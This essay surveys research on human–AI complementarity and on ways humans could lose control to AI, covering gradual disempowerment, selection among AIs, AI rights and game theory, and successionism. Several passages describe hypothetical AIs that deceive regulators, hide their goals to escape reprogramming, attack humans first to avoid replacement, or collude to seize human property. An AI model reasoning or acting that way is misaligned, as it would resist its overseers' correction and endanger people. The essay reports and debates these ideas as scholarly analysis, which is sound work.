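*Complementarity* means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. If it lasted, people would have more leverage, because companies and governments would have a practical reason to keep them involved in important decisions, even without a law that required it.

In the largest review of early experiments, human–AI teams did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and estimated the gap at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did better than the human alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan (2024), teams often fell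 short when they had to make decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks.

The experiments are dated, since nearly all of them used systems far weaker than today's. But the pattern is troubling because, as AI overtakes people at more tasks, more teams will be of the kind in which the human made the results worse. A likely reason is that people have to judge when to trust the AI, and someone who is worse at a task than the AI will often overrule its correct answers and accept its wrong ones.

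*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a similar result from a later medical trial. Fifty doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Those who could consult the chatbot GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had little training in using the chatbot, so better teamwork might have closed some of the gap.

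Results from experiments with programmers have varied more. In a 2025 randomised trial, AI agents reduced the productivity of experienced developers by 19%, while other studies found gains of 35% to 40%. But these studies compare people with AI to people without it, so they cannot show whether the AI would have done better alone.

Chess is the clearest case of human–AI teamwork losing its value. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the next year Kasparov helped to launch "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were skilled at directing the programs and comparing their suggestions. So for some years, people could improve the play of machines that could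 already beat them. The programs have since become so strong that a player who overrules one is much more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. People still play chess professionally because audiences want to watch people play.

Most work is less tidy than chess, which has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. In software, where AI has gone furthest, human work still limited the final output in 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, including agents that work alone, the number of commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%. In the four app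 marketplaces they also studied, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. If the two start out equally important at some stage of production, even an infinite supply of AI work would raise that stage's output by only about 26%.

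A low elasticity shows that the process needs people, but not that people are better than AI at their part of it. A company that requires a human to approve every change will have a human bottleneck even if an AI reviewer would catch more errors. The researchers expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes code that needs less checking or takes over the later stages, but by early 2026 it had not obviously loosened. The first generation of tools, which only suggested code as the developer typed, raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. The full set of tools raised commits five times as much but releases only three times as much.

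Human involvement matters most in AI companies' own research, because AI that could improve itself without human help might quickly stop needing people elsewhere. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

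By the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is compatible with the earlier account, because the newspaper describes AI as helping scientists to design and train its successors, so the scientists still have a role. The 88% figure also covers very different kinds of involvement. An engineer who redesigns a change and one who only gives the AI general direction could both count towards it, but only the first would be hard to replace.

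Complementarity in software therefore looks temporary, although it could last a long time. It has already continued past the point when AI began to write most of the code, much as human chess players stayed useful for years after Deep Blue. People are most likely to keep the job of deciding what the software is for, because that depends on the preferences of the people using the AI. But AI could become better than those people at predicting their preferences, and a busy manager may then be glad to let it choose.

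## How humans could lose or keep control without a takeover

A manager might let AI make a decision because it chooses better. If enough people do the same, humans might give up control one decision at a time, without anyone seizing it.

### Handing decisions to AI

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) starts with driving. Once AI drives better than people do, a human at the wheel may become a disadvantage and then a rarity. The same could happen wherever people now use their judgement:

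1. AI will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give AI most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI will often be able to make other decisions too, by manipulating situations.
4. If AI makes most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

AI might not even need to think better than people, since being cheaper or faster could be enough.

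The third step is closer to a takeover than to delegation, because an AI that uses manipulation to gain influence over decisions is already pursuing something its owners did not ask for. Without that step, the argument depends mostly on the fourth. AI Impacts lists the main objection to the fourth step, which is that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even if it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. For example, a driver who follows her satnav at every junction has still chosen where to go. So we cannot tell who is in control by counting the decisions that AI makes.

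The driver stays in control because she can tell whether she has arrived, and can switch the satnav off and read a map. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes an eight-year-old who has neither advantage. He inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust, so he must hire someone to run it until he grows up. Many adults want the job because the company is worth so much. He cannot tell from interviews, trial periods or references who would look after his interests and who is merely good at seeming to.

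Part of the boy's problem is that the manager may be dishonest, which makes this a case for the full version of the second species argument. But even with an honest manager he would be in a weak position, because he could not spot the manager's mistakes or do without the manager. People could end up in the same position simply by relying on AI because it is convenient. If people forgot how to run the electricity grid, they would still have the right to switch off the AI that ran it, but doing so would cause a blackout.

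### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how whole societies could lose control step by step as their institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. States and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent. If AI removes that need, they lose much of their reason to treat people well.

In the economy, companies replace workers and then managers with AI, so people have less income and less influence over what the economy produces. In culture, AI makes more of what people read and watch. Customs that ruined or killed their followers used to spread poorly because they needed living people to pass them on, but AI could keep such customs going without people. Governments could tax AI companies instead of workers and keep order with automated police. They would then have less to fear from unhappy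 citizens, as some oil-rich states already do.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-made culture can make the result seem normal. Citizens who object have no labour to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become permanent and even lead to extinction, since keeping people alive takes resources that institutions could use for something else. They don't think aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would be enough, since an AI could faithfully serve a ministry that had stopped serving the public.

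This account doesn't require any AI to have a hostile goal, so it is close to the capability-only version. But it also depends on weak institutions, because AI's superior ability causes harm only where institutions have no other strong reason to serve people.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that all humans would lose out unless AI were also misaligned. If people own the AIs, the income that used to go to workers will go to human owners, who can have AI invest it. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, or governments could tax them heavily. Davidson instead expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Only a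 few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control.

In an interview, Rob Wiblin put a similar objection about ownership to one of Kulveit's co-authors, who argued that competition could still cause a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI.

Defenders of the argument also reply that legal ownership is not the same as control. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. This example also counts against them, because British monarchs did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave up powers partly for fear of what might happen if they refused. A better argument is that income from property depends entirely on the state protecting it. Someone who loses her savings can recover by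 working, but not if nobody needs her work.

If Davidson is right, some humans would still be in charge, so AI would not become the dominant "species". Everyone else, though, would have lost their share of control.

A different criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit's account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as though societies would slide towards disaster without noticing. In practice, people form movements, demand laws and sometimes reverse a trend. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives. This criticism is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment. But resistance is most likely to work early, while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers, so people would have to object before the worst effects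 had reached them.

### Competition between AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will also change what AIs are like. He notes that natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever there is variation, traits pass from one generation to the next, and some variants tend to spread more than others. AIs vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers abandon those that perform badly. An AI that deceives regulators for its company's benefit, or makes itself hard to replace, may spread faster than one that does neither. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish because they promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they have any feelings about it.

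Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this process looks more like domestication. People bred dogs for obedience, while wolves, which bred on their own, stayed dangerous. Developers can likewise select for docile AI, even in a ruthless market, because customers want docility. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

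The low cheating rates of some newer models fit the domestication account. But developers, like breeders, can select only for traits they notice, and customers do not always want what is good for them. Davidson, trying to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, imagines hundreds of companies selling AIs that flatter their users and play down the long-term risks. People buy them to get ahead of one another, and this competition can make the AIs worse without any of them escaping.

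### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect humans to keep control of even very capable AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, rather than how the intelligence of species compares. Technology has already made humans vastly more powerful, and AI could add to that power. People can also decide how much power an AI gets. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access it needs, auditing it before use, and monitoring it so that a human can step in when it behaves unexpectedly.

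They also expect careful organisations to adopt AI slowly. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills that would help it gain power.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in 2025 that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and added that they had mostly done so without going through their hospitals. Human performance in persuasion and forecasting has kept improving, so there is little reason to think today's best people have reached the limit of what is possible.

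The AI Futures Project agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they provide more time. It compares relying on controls against a superintelligence to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and says it would be better not to have such an enemy.

The figure for doctors shows that AI can spread quickly, but not that doctors have lost control, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is a sound reply to the version of the argument that relies only on capability, because a brilliant AI with no access to anything has little power. The distinction is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, in which people keep granting AI access because they benefit from it.

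By November 2026, the two sides were closer in their views of the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect rapid progress to continue, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI has effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence. Kulveit and colleagues also stress institutions, but are much less hopeful that institutions will adapt in time.

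### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson would rely more on shared law than on controlling AI or giving it human values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that if you had to retire to a foreign country, you would care more about whether its inhabitants respected your property than whether they shared your values. He thinks that if robots became far more capable than people, humans could live like wealthy retirees, provided the robots dealt with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

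Hanson's retirees are safe, in that they survive and live well, but they lack control. They could not change the country's laws or stop the other inhabitants from changing them. Their safety also depends on the robots having a reason to keep humans under the shared law.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If a company owns the AI and can reprogram it at any moment, the AI has a reason to hide its goal and try to escape. If the AI can own property and trade, it may get more paperclips by earning money than by stealing, because people could shut it down for theft. Barnett would still keep some controls on AI and does not suggest giving it every right it asks for.

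The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a misaligned AI would look for ways around any law. AIs do not get ill, so one might profit from secretly releasing a pandemic even with a 40% chance of being caught. Most people do not look for schemes like this because they care a great deal about fitting in, but AI may not. Barnett answered that people with very different values usually live together peacefully, and that rational opponents go to war when they fail to strike a bargain. Byrnes responded that AIs could strike a bargain with each other to take everything humans own and share it out.

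### A game between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue for AI rights. They consider AI that is partly misaligned, plans ahead, and might defeat humans but could not be sure of winning. The law now treats AI as property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would back the company. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack humans first.

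Each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disable the opponent for good, since one that recovered could strike back. The payoffs are only illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI makes no difference, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

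A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them, but the law makes them treat it better, which moves 1,500 of their 5,000 to the AI. The AI would get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by attacking. Humans would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 for leaving the AI alone, so neither side would gain by switching. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, and only 3,999 would be available. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money.

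Humans and AIs could both gain from contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts can enforce small deals like this, but a treaty not to attack would be worthless because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. For contracts to work, the AI must be able to keep what it earns and sue people who harm it. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a surprise attack.

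Trading is then the AI's best choice if it expects humans to trade. If it expects them to attack, it should still attack, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Because contracts make peace possible but not certain, Salib and Goldstein favour granting these rights early, as a sign that humans intend to cooperate.

Their calculation assumes that the AI values a deal in the distant future as much as one today. They say that relaxing this assumption would generally only raise the number of deals required, but that is true only if the AI is very patient. If each deal were worth 0.1% less to it than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and the AI would do better to attack.

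Peace also depends on humans having something to sell to AI. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to argue that they would, but accept that trade would fail in an energy shortage. If the labour share shrinks as Restrepo describes, AI might gain very little from trade even if it continued. If each deal were worth a thousandth as much, AI would need about 1.7 million deals to match the value of an attack.

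If AI already held most of the wealth, it would have less to gain by taking the rest, but probably less to fear from a fight. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, two equal sides each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each side more than that. Now suppose AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%. AI can expect about 98% from fighting, so it would accept peace only if humans took no more than about 2%. In a very rich world, that share might keep everyone comfortable, but it would not let humans decide what happened to the other 98%.

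Rights could also make matters worse by giving AI time and money to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is a risk, so they would not give AI rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself, and would require it to report how it uses its computing power. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, so that war would remain damaging to AI. These measures would help keep the two sides balanced, but humans would need enough control to enforce them. Salib and Goldstein also agree that rights would not protect anyone against an AI that could win with almost no losses.

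### Accepting succession

Some people think humans should not try to stay in charge. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable, and suggested that people could think of AI as their offspring and take pride in its achievements.

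Sutton's last premise is the capability-only version of the second species argument, so the same objections apply to it. Unlike most people who make that argument, he denies that the result would be a catastrophe.

The main reply is that a more intelligent successor need not be a better one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned of a "Disneyland without children", a future full of technological marvels but with no one conscious to enjoy them. Parents can usually count on their children having feelings and caring about some of the same things, but nobody yet knows how to ensure either in AI. Succession could also harm people who are alive now and never agreed to it. And successionism may spread for reasons unrelated to its merits. In Davidson's scenario, people adopt it partly because it justifies how they already make money.
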